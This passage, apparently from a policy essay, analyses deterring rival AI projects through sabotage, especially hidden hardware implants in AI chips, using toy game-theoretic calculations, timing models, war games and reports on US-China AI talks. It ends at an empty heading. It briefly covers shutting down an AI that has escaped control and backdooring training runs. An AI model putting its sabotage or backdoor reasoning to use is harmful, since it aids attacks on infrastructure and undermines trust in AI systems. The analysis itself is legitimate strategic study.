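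Attacks on the electricity supply may also fail. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied how American authorities could shut down an AI system that had escaped control. They report that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. An implant in the chips would at least avoid that problem.

Some evidence supports the view that threatened sabotage could deter an AI project. A special forces operator told Harris and Harris that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large data centre, which Harris and Harris value at about $2 billion. The site's head of security told them repairs would take six months to a year. According to TIME's account of their report, China might also delay shipments of the replacement parts. But Harris and Harris redacted the details of the attack,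 and an operator told them that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the least expensive versions of it. A state that wanted to threaten this attack would face the same problem as the owner of an implant, because describing the threat would prompt the target to fix the vulnerability.

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a problem that would remain even if sabotage worked perfectly. A rival would lose its project whether it halted voluntarily or continued and was sabotaged, so it may decide that it might as well continue.

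A little algebra shows how serious this is. Let V be the value of success to B, H the value of holding back, c the cost of trying, and p B's estimate of the chance that A will end the project by sabotage. Following the RAND argument, assume that sabotage leaves B where it would have been if it had held back, except that it has spent c. Going ahead is then worth (1 − p)V + pH − c, and B prefers to hold back only if p is greater than 1 − c/(V − H). With c fixed at 20, as in the earlier example, some invented values give these results:

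| Situation | Value of success | Value of holding back | B holds back if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier example | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| Success is worth ten times as much | 1,000 | 0 | 98% |
| A builds superintelligence if B stops | 100 | −100 | 90% |
| A also slows down if B stops | 100 | 50 | 60% |

The higher B thinks the stakes are, the more certain sabotage must be to deter it. This is a problem for MAIM, because its supporters say the stakes are enormous. Deterrence is even harder if sabotage only delays the project. Suppose a delayed success is still worth 50 to B and holding back is worth nothing. Then B gains 30 by going ahead even if A is certain to sabotage the project. A delay could still deter B if it let A finish first and made a late success worthless.

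Abecassis concludes that A would probably need to threaten punishment against targets other than the project, with a greater risk of escalation. But he acknowledges that cautious leaders might decline a gamble that looks good on average because they fear losing a huge investment or starting a conflict.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence, because if the threat of sabotage applies mainly to an intelligence recursion, the state has a reason to choose a less dangerous method. They also describe MAIM as a way to hold off dangerous projects for some years until states have a more stable arrangement, so a delay would count as a partial success. Both points are reasonable, but neither implies that B will call off its project.

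On the table's numbers, A does more to deter B by offering to slow down, as in the last row, than by raising the chance of successful sabotage from 60% to 80%. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American AI projects, it would probably also limit its own in exchange for an American slowdown. The United States would then give up much less by holding back.

One clear advantage of implants over missiles is that they can reach many sites at once. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Chips from one production line go to many data centres, so an implant added on that line could end up in all of them. Even so, the rival could keep training on chips without the implant. If the implant disabled 60% of the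 rival's chips, a training run with four months left would need ten months on the rest.

Whether the implant pauses chips or destroys them also matters. If B halts its project, it can use its chips for something else. If A's implant would destroy them, being sabotaged is clearly worse than halting, and the RAND argument no longer holds in its simple form. For example, if the chips are worth 30 to B, the threshold in the first row of the table falls from 80% to about 62%. A destructive implant is therefore probably the strongest deterrent of this kind, but B would have to believe in it beforehand. A would also be threatening to destroy billions of dollars' worth of property, which B might treat as an act of war.

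### Red lines and the timing of an attack

A also has to know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney describe "salami slicing", in which a state moves towards superintelligence in steps so small that none clearly justifies an attack. Employees of leading AI companies told Harris and Harris in February 2025 that AI was already writing as much as half of their company's code, and that they expected this to reach 75% by the end of that year. Such a share can keep rising without any particular day on which AI research becomes automatic.

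Hendrycks and Khoja would still draw the red line at an intelligence recursion. They expect the recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to disrupt it. Abecassis replies that a red line there is about as late as anyone could react, and that the process might be too quick for outsiders to notice and stop. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states may need earlier red lines, and say that inspections and other transparency measures would help enforce them.

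The MAIM paper suggests that A could use the threat of sabotage to demand those inspections. But as Abecassis points out, A can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see without the inspections. He would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Those are easier to observe, but drawing the line there would delay some of the benefits of AI.

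In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives further reasons why a rival's progress is hard to observe. Counting chips and data centres may miss progress that comes from better algorithms. Arnold cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that surprised senior American policymakers, partly because its developers had needed much less computing power than American companies. Progress may also come in bursts and at many sites at once, and the spying needed to track it may look like, or become, an attempt to steal the technology.

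A state with poor intelligence about a rival's AI projects may sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Suppose 5% of state B's large projects are dangerous, and state A's intelligence services raise the alarm for 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. Only about a third of the alarms will be correct. Attacking after an alarm is still worthwhile for A if missing a dangerous project would be more than about twice as bad for it as sabotaging a harmless one, and Arnold thinks a state that misses one could lose its independence. B can work this out too, and may strike first because it expects A to attack.

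Hendrycks and Khoja say that such dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is partly right, since governments would have reason to fear one another's AI projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a policy of sabotaging threatening projects makes each misjudgement more dangerous. Rehman and colleagues feared the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

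An implant could make a mistaken attack more or less likely. Because the implant is already in place, A doesn't need weeks to prepare an attack and can wait for better information. But if A worries that B is about to retire or inspect the chips, it has a reason to act before the information is good. An implant also makes a mistaken attack seem less serious, because nobody dies and A can deny responsibility. The main restraint is that A may be able to use the implant only once, so using it on a harmless project would leave A without it for a dangerous one.

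### Claiming implants that do not exist

Delaney suggests that China might put trojans and malicious code into American training runs "or claim that they have done so". In either case, he writes, the United States might stop trusting its own models for sensitive purposes, and so find it harder to turn a lead in AI into military dominance. He mentions this briefly, in reply to the objection that the United States could keep racing despite sabotage. Backdooring a training run needn't involve the chips, but a false claim about chips could have the same effect.

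This sort of bluff can work at a much lower level of belief than one meant to make B give up its project. In the earlier example, B had to be about 89% sure that an implant existed before it would stop. Now suppose B is deciding whether to use an AI system in a military command network. The system is worth 10 to B if it is sound, but B would lose 490 if an enemy could disable it in a war. B should leave the system out if it thinks the chance of an implant is above 2%.

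Suppose B thinks there is a 1.5% chance that A has an implant. B also thinks that every state with an implant would say so and that half of those without one would lie. If A claims to have an implant, B's estimate rises to about 3%, and B keeps the system out of the network even though it thinks the claim is almost certainly false. The claim changes B's decision only because B's estimate was already close to its limit. If B had started at 0.1%, the claim would have raised its estimate to only 0.2%, and its decision would have stayed the same. If B had started at 10%, it would have kept the system out without the claim.

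American suspicion may already be high. Harris and Harris warn that a national superintelligence project using the present supply chain could install Chinese "trojan horses" in its most sensitive data centres. They cite a news report that Chinese-made electrical transformers have contained back-door electronics. They also worry about the small controllers that monitor a server's temperature and power, because one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the chips for them and is an obvious target for Chinese intelligence. Screening parts on arrival would help, but Harris and Harris don't think it is enough against an attacker that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control every step from mining the minerals to installing the finished parts.

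Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, but they mostly quote them anonymously and redact the technical details, so outsiders can't check the most alarming claims. They say the United States shouldn't abandon a superintelligence project because of the danger of compromised parts, but should make more of the parts itself and disrupt its adversaries' similar projects. If Washington took this advice, fear of Chinese implants would lead to a more secure American project and more sabotage of Chinese ones. If China bluffed about its implants, it would strengthen the case for these measures and could lose whatever real access it has.

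Even if a bluff succeeded, B's chips would keep running. B might not trust them with nuclear command but still use them to automate its AI research, which is what Hendrycks and Khoja most want to prevent. The United States might also mistake a sincere Chinese threat for a bluff, according to Delaney, who notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

In his review, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. If both happen, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that all three will happen, which is not the same as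 the chance that threats of this kind would work.

Delaney describes his 25% result as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, however, the chance of that delay is 42%, because it happens before the United States decides whether to back down. The 25% is the chance that China attacks, causes the delay and makes the United States back down. It also leaves out the most successful kind of deterrence, in which the United States believes the threat and never begins to race, although Delaney discusses that possibility separately. The inputs are personal judgements, and a reader who commented on the review preferred 90%, 95% and 70%, which multiply to about 60%, though for milder sabotage.

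### Resilience and restraint instead of threats

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would rather make AI projects hard to sabotage than have states threaten to sabotage them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* addresses the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Under the strategy, which is inspired by the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to get the country through the transition without a disaster, whatever course the race takes, and to keep its options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

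Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would back this up with good intelligence about each other and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. The most important part is resilience, which includes dispersing and hiding parts of the AI infrastructure, defending them and keeping spares. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by keeping both sides permanently ready to strike first. He believes nuclear peace depended on each side knowing that the other could retaliate after an attack, so that neither could gain by striking first.

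Mazarr's optimism depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually, and much earlier in some fields than in others, so that a rival never faces a single moment when it must attack or lose everything. An excerpt from a July 2026 RAND report partly supports him, arguing that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it managed the risks better. But if recursive self-improvement gave one state an enormous lead within months, a promise not to interfere would be very hard to keep. Mazarr accepts that such a sharp threshold could change the situation, and that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

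Supporters of MAIM think resilience can itself be dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state that heavily protects a secret project may appear to be preparing to dominate everyone else, and that its rivals may panic. Delaney argues that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see the projects and interfere with them. A supporter of the race should instead want protected, dispersed data centres and a promise of severe retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), partly because it could provoke a preventive war. They recommend international cooperation and are more tentative about deterrence.

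Hidden implants fit badly into either approach. If the United States promised not to attack Chinese AI projects and China then found American implants in its chips, it would probably conclude that the promise was worthless, even if the implants predated it. The United States could not easily prove that it had removed them all, or that it had never planted any. Under MAIM, states would accept some vulnerability for the sake of stability. A government might agree to build a data centre within reach of missiles, but it seems unlikely to knowingly leave a rival's implants in its own chips.

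An AI project also needs a different kind of resilience against implants than against bombing. Ten data centres in different places are harder to bomb than one, but the same implant can stop them all if their chips come from the same compromised batch. Buying chips from several suppliers would help more, although a state that is short of chips may not have that choice.

### Government positions and the US-China channel

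No government has publicly adopted sabotage of rival AI projects as a deterrent. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Harris and Harris's call to disrupt rival projects is advice from a private firm.

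Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the United States and China had just held their first AI dialogue, even though President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. American officials then announced plans for a line of communication about AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the Washington summit that followed ended without a formal AI agreement.

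According to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. The White House statement refers to "super intelligence" where the Chinese one refers to AI, but Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, explains that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. The wording therefore doesn't confine the talks to superintelligence in the sense used by Hendrycks and colleagues.

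The text announcing the dialogue and the channel contains no red lines and no promise to refrain from sabotage, but the two governments could still use the dialogue to discuss both. An American official could privately tell a Chinese official which kinds of project would alarm Washington, and ask which would alarm Beijing. That would reduce the vagueness that Wildeford and Delaney complain about. It would do little to make a claim about a secret implant more believable, because a government can bluff as easily in private as in public.

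The incident channel would be most useful after something had gone wrong. If a large Chinese data centre failed without explanation, Chinese officials could ask whether the United States was responsible. They would learn little from a denial, since a guilty government would deny it too, but much more from an admission. If an American implant went off by accident during a crisis over Taiwan, admitting it might persuade China that the failure was not the start of a war. But China would then know about the implant and start replacing the chips.

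## What models and war games show about holding, revealing or using a hidden capability

If state A has implants in state B's chips, it can keep the implants in reserve, tell B about them or use them. Simple arithmetic can show what these choices depend on, and researchers have built models and games about similar choices with other weapons.

### How an announcement changes the rival's sums

This illustrative example uses invented numbers, and its letters have different meanings from those in earlier examples. B gains V if its AI project succeeds, loses C if A sabotages it, and gets 0 if it holds back. B thinks A has an implant in B's chips with probability p, and that the implant would work with probability q if A used it. B therefore puts the chance of losing its project at pq, so the expected value of going ahead is (1 − pq)V − pqC, or V − pq(V + C). B goes ahead as long as pq is below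 V/(V + C).

If V is 100 and C is 25, the threshold is 0.8. Before A says anything, B puts p at 0.3 and q at 0.6, so pq is 0.18. That is far below the threshold, and going ahead has an expected value of 77.5 for B.

Now suppose A makes a convincing announcement that raises p to 0.95. If B did nothing, going ahead would be worth only 28.75. But B will probably inspect its chips and take precautions. If these cut q to 0.12, going ahead is worth 85.75 minus the cost K of the inspection, so B is better off than before the announcement unless K is more than 8.25. B's project is also more likely to succeed, even though A's threat was true and B believed it.

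The announcement would deter B only if K were more than 85.75 and B had to inspect the chips before using them, perhaps because its own security service insisted. If B could skip the inspection, it would go ahead however high K was, because going ahead uninspected is still worth 28.75.

A does better with other numbers. In this table, the loss from sabotage is 25 except in the last row, and p rises from 0.3 to 0.95 in every row.

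| Case | Going ahead before the announcement | After it, uninspected | After it, inspected, before subtracting K | B holds back if K is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 77.5 | 28.75 | 85.75 | B never holds back |
| The implant works 90% of the time until B inspects | 66.25 | −6.9 | 85.75 | 85.75 |
| As above, but inspection only cuts this to 45% | 66.25 | −6.9 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| The first example, with a loss of 400 from sabotage | 10 | −185 | 43 | 43 |

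The third row is the most promising for A, since B can't do much about the implant even after learning of it. In the first example, a free inspection leaves B better off only if it cuts q below about 0.19, so it matters a great deal how well inspection works in laboratory tests. In the last row, A would do better to keep quiet if inspection turns out to be cheap, because B already suspects enough to have almost given up, and the announcement would raise the value of going ahead from 10 to as much as 43.

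The biggest omission is delay. Suppose the inspection takes six months, and A's own project catches up so much in that time that success is worth only 70 to B. Going ahead after the inspection is then worth about 59, even if the inspection is free. B still goes ahead, but it is worse off than before the announcement, and A has gained six months. That may be enough for A if it mainly wanted time. Delay can also favour B, as in the earlier example of a late success.

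The example also leaves out A's other means of sabotage, B's other chips and any retaliation. It treats A's decision to speak as given, although B might learn something from that choice. Raising p to 0.95 may be the hardest step, because a bare claim proves little.

### When to use something that works once

If A says nothing, B will probably go ahead, and A must decide when to use the implant. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this decision for any means of exploiting a weakness in a rival's computers. The owner may lose the capability by waiting, because the rival finds and fixes the weakness, but using it now may leave the owner without it for a more important occasion.

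In this model, a capability is described by two probabilities. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner leaves it alone. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner uses it now. The owner also knows today's stakes and how often stakes of each size come up, but not what next year's stakes will be. The best policy is to use the capability whenever the stakes reach a set threshold.

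Let f be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G the average gain when they do. Let d be the discount factor, which Axelrod and Iliev set at 0.9 because a gain next year is worth less than the same gain today. The value W of the capability is then

W = f(G + dSW) + (1 − f)dPW

The first part covers the years in which the owner uses the capability, gains G and may still have it afterwards. The second covers the years in which the owner waits. Solving for W gives

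W = fG / [1 − dP + fd(P − S)]

The owner picks the threshold that gives the highest W. The owner should therefore use the capability when the stakes exceed d(P − S)W, the future value that using it would destroy.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this by setting each year's stakes with the roll of a six-sided die. They first assume that stealth is half of persistence. If persistence is 10%, the owner should use the capability whatever the stakes, because it will probably be gone next year anyway. At 80%, the owner should wait for stakes of at least 3, and at 100%, for at least 4. Higher stealth reduces the reason to wait. If persistence stays at 80% and stealth rises to 80%, using the capability doesn't reduce its chance of surviving to the next year, so the owner should use it every year.

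Axelrod and Iliev's clearest example of bad timing is China's halt to rare earth exports in 2010. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China, which controlled 97% of the world's rare earth exports, stopped exporting them, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. They think China could have kept this power for years if it had not used it, and should have saved it for something more important. The threat worked only once, and it worked partly because nobody doubted that China had the rare earths.

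An implant that stops a data centre would probably have low stealth, like the export ban. Its persistence is harder to estimate. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the hundreds of vulnerabilities found in two web browsers over three years, which suggests that some weaknesses can stay secret for a long time. But even an implant that B never finds stops being useful when B retires the chip.

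### The pressure to use an implant before it is lost

The effect of retirement can be worked out for a case in which B keeps its chips for four years and A has a 90% chance each year of keeping its implant secret. Using the implant exposes it for good, so its stealth is zero. The stakes in international crises vary much more than rolls of a die, so this example uses Axelrod and Iliev's more uneven version, in which each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The discount factor is again 0.9.

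In the fourth year, A has no future use to protect. In the third, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 times the average stake of 10.5, or about 8.5, so A should use the implant only if the stake is higher than that. Working backwards in the same way gives the thresholds for the earlier years. The last column assumes that A loses 10 whenever it uses the implant, to allow for retaliation.

| Year of the chips' life | Lowest stakes worth acting on | The same, if using the implant costs A 10 |
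|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| Second | 11.1 | 15.8 |
| Third | 8.5 | 13.8 |
| Fourth | 0 | 10 |

In the middle column, A saves the implant for a serious crisis for the first three years, then becomes willing to use it over almost anything. This shift is less extreme if A would suffer retaliation, but A still becomes more willing to attack as the chips age, even though B has done nothing new.

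A planned inspection has a similar effect. Suppose A learns in the second year that B is about to examine its chips and has an 80% chance of finding the implant. The lowest stakes at which using the implant is worthwhile fall from 11.1 to about 2.5, or from 15.8 to 11.3 when the harm from retaliation is included. B's inspection could therefore provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. An announcement by A could also lead to an attack, because once B starts replacing its chips, A must soon carry out its threat or lose the means to do so. That deadline might make the threat a little more believable, but it would also leave both governments less time to negotiate.

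A would feel less pressure if it could count on getting implants into every new generation of chips. With the same numbers and no retirement date, its threshold would stay the same, and in any year it would wait for stakes of about 14. But A would have to be confident that it would still have access to B's supply chain several years later.

The model also gives reason to doubt that A would hold a very stealthy implant in reserve. If the implant had an 80% chance of surviving each use because the failures it caused looked like ordinary faults, the threshold would fall from about 14 to under 4, and A would use it fairly often for covert sabotage. The implants most worth saving for a major crisis are those whose effects everyone would notice, though A can save them only while they remain undiscovered.

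In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Elisabeth Paulson and Christopher Griffin of Penn State University argue that Axelrod and Iliev's model defines the stakes too vaguely, since people in a polarised government may treat every situation as high-stakes. They also object that the model leaves out losses that continue after the victim discovers an attack, such as damage to diplomatic relations. In their own version, if gains and losses stay constant or shrink at a steady rate, the owner should use the weapon immediately or never. This partly agrees with Axelrod and Iliev, who also find no reason to wait when the stakes never change.

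A might well decide never to use an implant, because if the world learned that the United States had planted implants in American-designed accelerators, the damage to the companies that sell them could last for years. An implant does not threaten a rival who knows that A would never use it.

Paulson and Griffin also simulated gains that move up and down at random, running 10,000 trials of ten steps each. The best time was typically the last step when the movements were small, and usually around the first when they were large. They picked the best date for each trial after seeing how the gains turned out, which no government can do, so the result is a poor guide to policy. But it shows that advice about timing can change completely depending on the assumed size of the movements, which nobody can measure well.

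B makes no choices in any of these calculations. Axelrod and Iliev leave the case where both sides can exploit each other's weaknesses for later work. If A and B both had implants, each might worry that the other was about to use its implants or lose them, and a search for foreign implants could look like preparation for an attack.

### Whether doubt alone could deter

A could also refuse to confirm or deny that it has implants. Israel has long done this with its nuclear weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows how such a policy can sometimes make everyone safer.

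Their model has a small power, which may secretly try to build advanced weapons, and a big power, which must decide whether to attack it. The big power may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always attacks, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed. The small power doesn't know which it faces. The big power can't see whether the small power is armed, but weapons inspectors could find out, and in the model they make no mistakes.

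If inspectors always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power is an easy target for an opportunist, so it tries to arm. If it refuses inspections, an opportunist may hold back because the small power might be armed. The small power then gets some protection without paying for weapons. This gives it less reason to build them, so the big power may face fewer armed countries.

Whether this works depends on the cost of weapons. If they are so expensive that the small power wouldn't build them anyway, ambiguity gives the big power nothing. If they are very cheap, the small power probably builds them with or without ambiguity, and an opportunist would rather know the truth. When the cost is in between, Baliga and Sjöström find that every type of big power can be better off with ambiguity. The small power may still suffer, because some opportunists take the risk and attack a country that turns out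 to be armed.

A small power with weapons also has a reason not to show them. In the model, there is a slight chance that the small power is a "crazy" type that might share its weapons with terrorists. A big power that sees the weapons may conclude that it faces this type and attack. A could provoke a similar reaction by announcing an implant, because B would learn about the chips and also how far A was willing to go.

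Baliga and Sjöström's result gives little support for using an unconfirmed implant as a deterrent, however. In their model, the small power can preserve doubt by turning inspectors away, but A can't stop B from inspecting its own chips if B has the equipment and time. Inspection in the model also leaves the small power armed, and it may even want to reveal its weapons to deter an opportunist. If B finds an implant, by contrast, it can start isolating or replacing the chips.

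Another difference is how much the rival stands to lose. A small chance of nuclear retaliation can deter an attack because the loss would be enormous compared with the gain. In the first example above, B puts the chance of successful sabotage at 18% while A keeps quiet. That would deter B only if its loss from sabotage were more than about 456, over four and a half times what it would gain from success. Losing a training run, or even all the chips, would probably be a smaller loss than that for a state that expects superintelligence to transform its position. A would need to add a severe punishment, which would then provide most of the deterrence.

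In the late 1990s, after Iraq had lost its weapons of mass destruction, Saddam Hussein tried to benefit from doubt about whether it still had them. Baliga and Sjöström recount that when he told his inner circle the weapons were gone, he rejected a suggestion that Iraq remove all doubt, because he thought this would embolden his enemies. The United States still invaded in 2003. The case shows how badly the policy can go for a state that relies on it, but it doesn't refute the model, which allows for hawks.

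Brett Benson and Quan Wen of Vanderbilt University reached a less favourable conclusion about ambiguity in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (2012). They ask why nearly all countries have accepted nuclear inspections if doubt is so useful. In their model, the big power can attack the small one, pay it to disarm, or do nothing. Ambiguity is best for both sides only under limited conditions, and otherwise it can lead to arming or war. Inspections usually make peace more likely. They also make the big power more willing to pay, because it can check that it is getting something in return.

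If A offered to disable its implants in return for B halting its project, B would have little reason to offer much, because it couldn't check what it was getting.

Benson and Wen argue that ambiguity about whether states have a weapon can last only if some of them really do. If doubt alone were enough to deter rivals, a state would have no reason to acquire the weapon, and its rivals would realise this and stop believing it had one. For A, hinting at implants would therefore work best if states were known to plant them, but buyers would then also inspect their chips more carefully.

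### Revealing a weapon during a crisis

Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu examine when a state should reveal a secret weapon during a crisis in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*. Most other work on secret weapons deals with long peacetime competition. Their study, published in December 2024 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, uses a mathematical model of an aggressor and a defender. They chose a model partly because states hide or exaggerate their military power, which makes the historical record a poor sample.

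In the model, a state may reveal a new capability instead of applying direct military pressure, so that the rival recalculates its chances and backs down. It may also reveal one to restrain a rival who enjoys taking risks, or to make up for a poor performance in another war that made it look weak.

The first reason is the most relevant to A, which might prefer revealing an implant to sending warships or threatening missile strikes. But the weapons Jensen and colleagues use as examples, such as hypersonic missiles, still work once a rival knows about them.

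Revealing an implant would therefore suit a short crisis better than a dispute over an AI project, which B can pause and resume. If A wanted B to call off an invasion planned for next week, B might not have time to replace the chips in its military data centres. A might do better to threaten something that B can't postpone, such as the use of AI in a war already under way, but then the threat would no longer deter the project.

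### Models of the race to advanced AI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race itself. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate, which means paying less attention to risk. Only one can get there first. Accelerating makes a country more likely to win, but if either country accelerates, both bear a shared cost, which represents dangers such as losing control of the system.

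The reward for coming first is F, the reward for coming second is L, and the shared cost of accelerating is c. If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. A country whose rival is cautious therefore gains (0.5 − x)(F − L) by accelerating, but incurs the cost c. When the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. When c is larger, both can stay at the baseline pace without either wanting to change, but both may also accelerate because neither trusts the other.

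If F is 100, L is 20 and x is 0.3, all invented values, the gain from accelerating is 16. A shared penalty of 10 would not stop the race, but a penalty of 20 could make restraint stable.

In a longer version, the countries choose again in each round until one develops AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if cautious development brings good returns in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to accelerate in every later round if the other accelerates once. The threat only works if each country can tell when the other accelerates, which is one reason Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize verification.

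The countries in this game can't sabotage each other, but adding an implant shows how belief in one would affect a country's choice. Suppose A would use its implant only if B accelerated, and B knows this. If A stayed cautious while B accelerated, A's chance of winning might then be 0.45 instead of 0.3, and B would gain only 4 by accelerating instead of 16. With a shared cost of 10, B would no longer have a reason to accelerate while A held back. If B didn't believe in the implant, it would still expect to gain 16 and would accelerate. If B thought A would use the implant whatever B did, caution wouldn't protect B, so the implant would give B no reason to slow down.

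Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information, which rules out hidden capabilities. They say later models could add private information. Their framework can help show what a threat might achieve if the other side believes it, but not how to make a secret threat believable.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also models the United States and China, and sabotage is central to it. In the simplest version, the two countries play once, and the dominant outcome is that they sabotage each other, even though cooperation would give them the highest economic growth. Adding repeated play, pre-emptive strikes or the prospect of "wonder weapons" makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

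This is closer to a warning about MAIM than to support for it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each side sabotages the other whatever the other does. Deterrence requires B to believe that A will leave its project alone if B holds back, but here A would sabotage it anyway.

### Simulated strikes on computing power

These games don't measure how much damage sabotage would do. A public model of military strikes on American and Chinese computing power gives some idea, although it covers physical attacks rather than implants. It combines forecasts of each country's supply of AI chips with estimates of how quickly AI software will improve. It then removes some of the chips and calculates how much longer the country would take to build very advanced AI, assuming it keeps racing.

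Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing AI chips had little effect on its AI schedule, because so many new and better chips were on the way. Attacks on the factories that make advanced chips had a peak effect nearly ten times as large, but only if they came before the country had installed most of the chips it needed. Combining the two kept the attack useful for longer. The most effective option was to keep destroying 90% of new computing power as it appeared, which would mean a sustained war against a nuclear-armed country.

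In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of at most three years. A serious attack would have to hit several dozen places. The defending government could recover much of what it had lost by taking over the surviving chips. When 90% of these chips went to the leading AI company in the model, this nearly cancelled the effect of the combined attack on data centres and factories. After some smaller attacks, the company ended up with more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

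Implants would avoid the problem of reaching dozens of sites, but new chips would be harder to deal with. Suppose B has 100 units of computing power and expects to add 150 over the next year. If A's implants disable 90 units, B will be back at 100 in about seven months, provided the new chips have no implants. If they do, A could cause more lasting damage, similar to the model's sustained attack but without missiles. But B would be looking for implants by then and might refuse to install anything from the same supplier. If that supplier was B's only source of good chips, the refusal could delay B longer than the original attack.

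The model's results depend on uncertain forecasts, and it covers only attacks on computing power. Sabotage of data, staff or software might work better or worse. The model also assumes that the defender can pay for new data centres after an attack, although private investors might be too frightened to do so. Even so, it weakens the argument that using an implant once could stop a determined state for good.

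### What happens when people play

Games with human players can bring in fear, pride and confusion, which the formal models leave out. *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the AI race, typically has four teams, which play technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that the companies generally end up racing. The companies emphasise safety to governments but often give it lower priority in private. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI.

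The developers also report that disruptions to the semiconductor supply chain slow AI progress in the game without stopping it, and make the situation less stable. Sabotage also slowed the projects in David Abecassis's tabletop exercises. Neither result is an independent measurement of what sabotage can do. Players choose whether to attack, but the designers or facilitators usually decide how much harm the attack does, so the delays may simply reflect what the designers believed about sabotage.

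The players' choices are more informative. They suggest that a state could be willing to attack a rival's AI project, which is one of the things B must believe to be deterred. They also suggest that the leading state may continue its project until it is attacked. Axios describes governments turning to force, but doesn't describe rivals backing down for fear of it. However, players have little to lose in a game, so they may take risks that a real president would not.

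RAND's Day After AGI exercises examine the problem from the American side. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a sequence of these exercises built around a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants face an acute crisis for American national or economic security that is also a sign of where AI is heading. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads them in working out what the crisis implies. The exercises are meant to show how the United States should prepare for such events, not to test whether a secret threat would stop a Chinese project.

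A game could test that fairly directly. The organisers would secretly give some of the teams playing A an implant and the others nothing, and let them all claim whatever they liked. The teams playing B would decide whether to inspect their chips, pay for replacements, carry on or stop. Over many games, the organisers could compare how often B stopped when A had an implant, when A was bluffing and when A kept quiet. They would need realistic figures for how often an inspection finds an implant and how often an implant works when A tries to use it.

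## What laboratory tests show about hiding and triggering chip implants

A deterrent implant would have to stay hidden for years, work on command across thousands of chips, and stop a project rather than briefly interrupt it. Researchers have tested how well inspection finds changes to a chip, though mostly on chips much simpler than AI accelerators. They have published very little on how reliably an implant would work in a rival's data centre. The best evidence is on how much broken hardware an AI project can survive, because companies that train large models report their hardware failures in some detail.

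### Staying hidden

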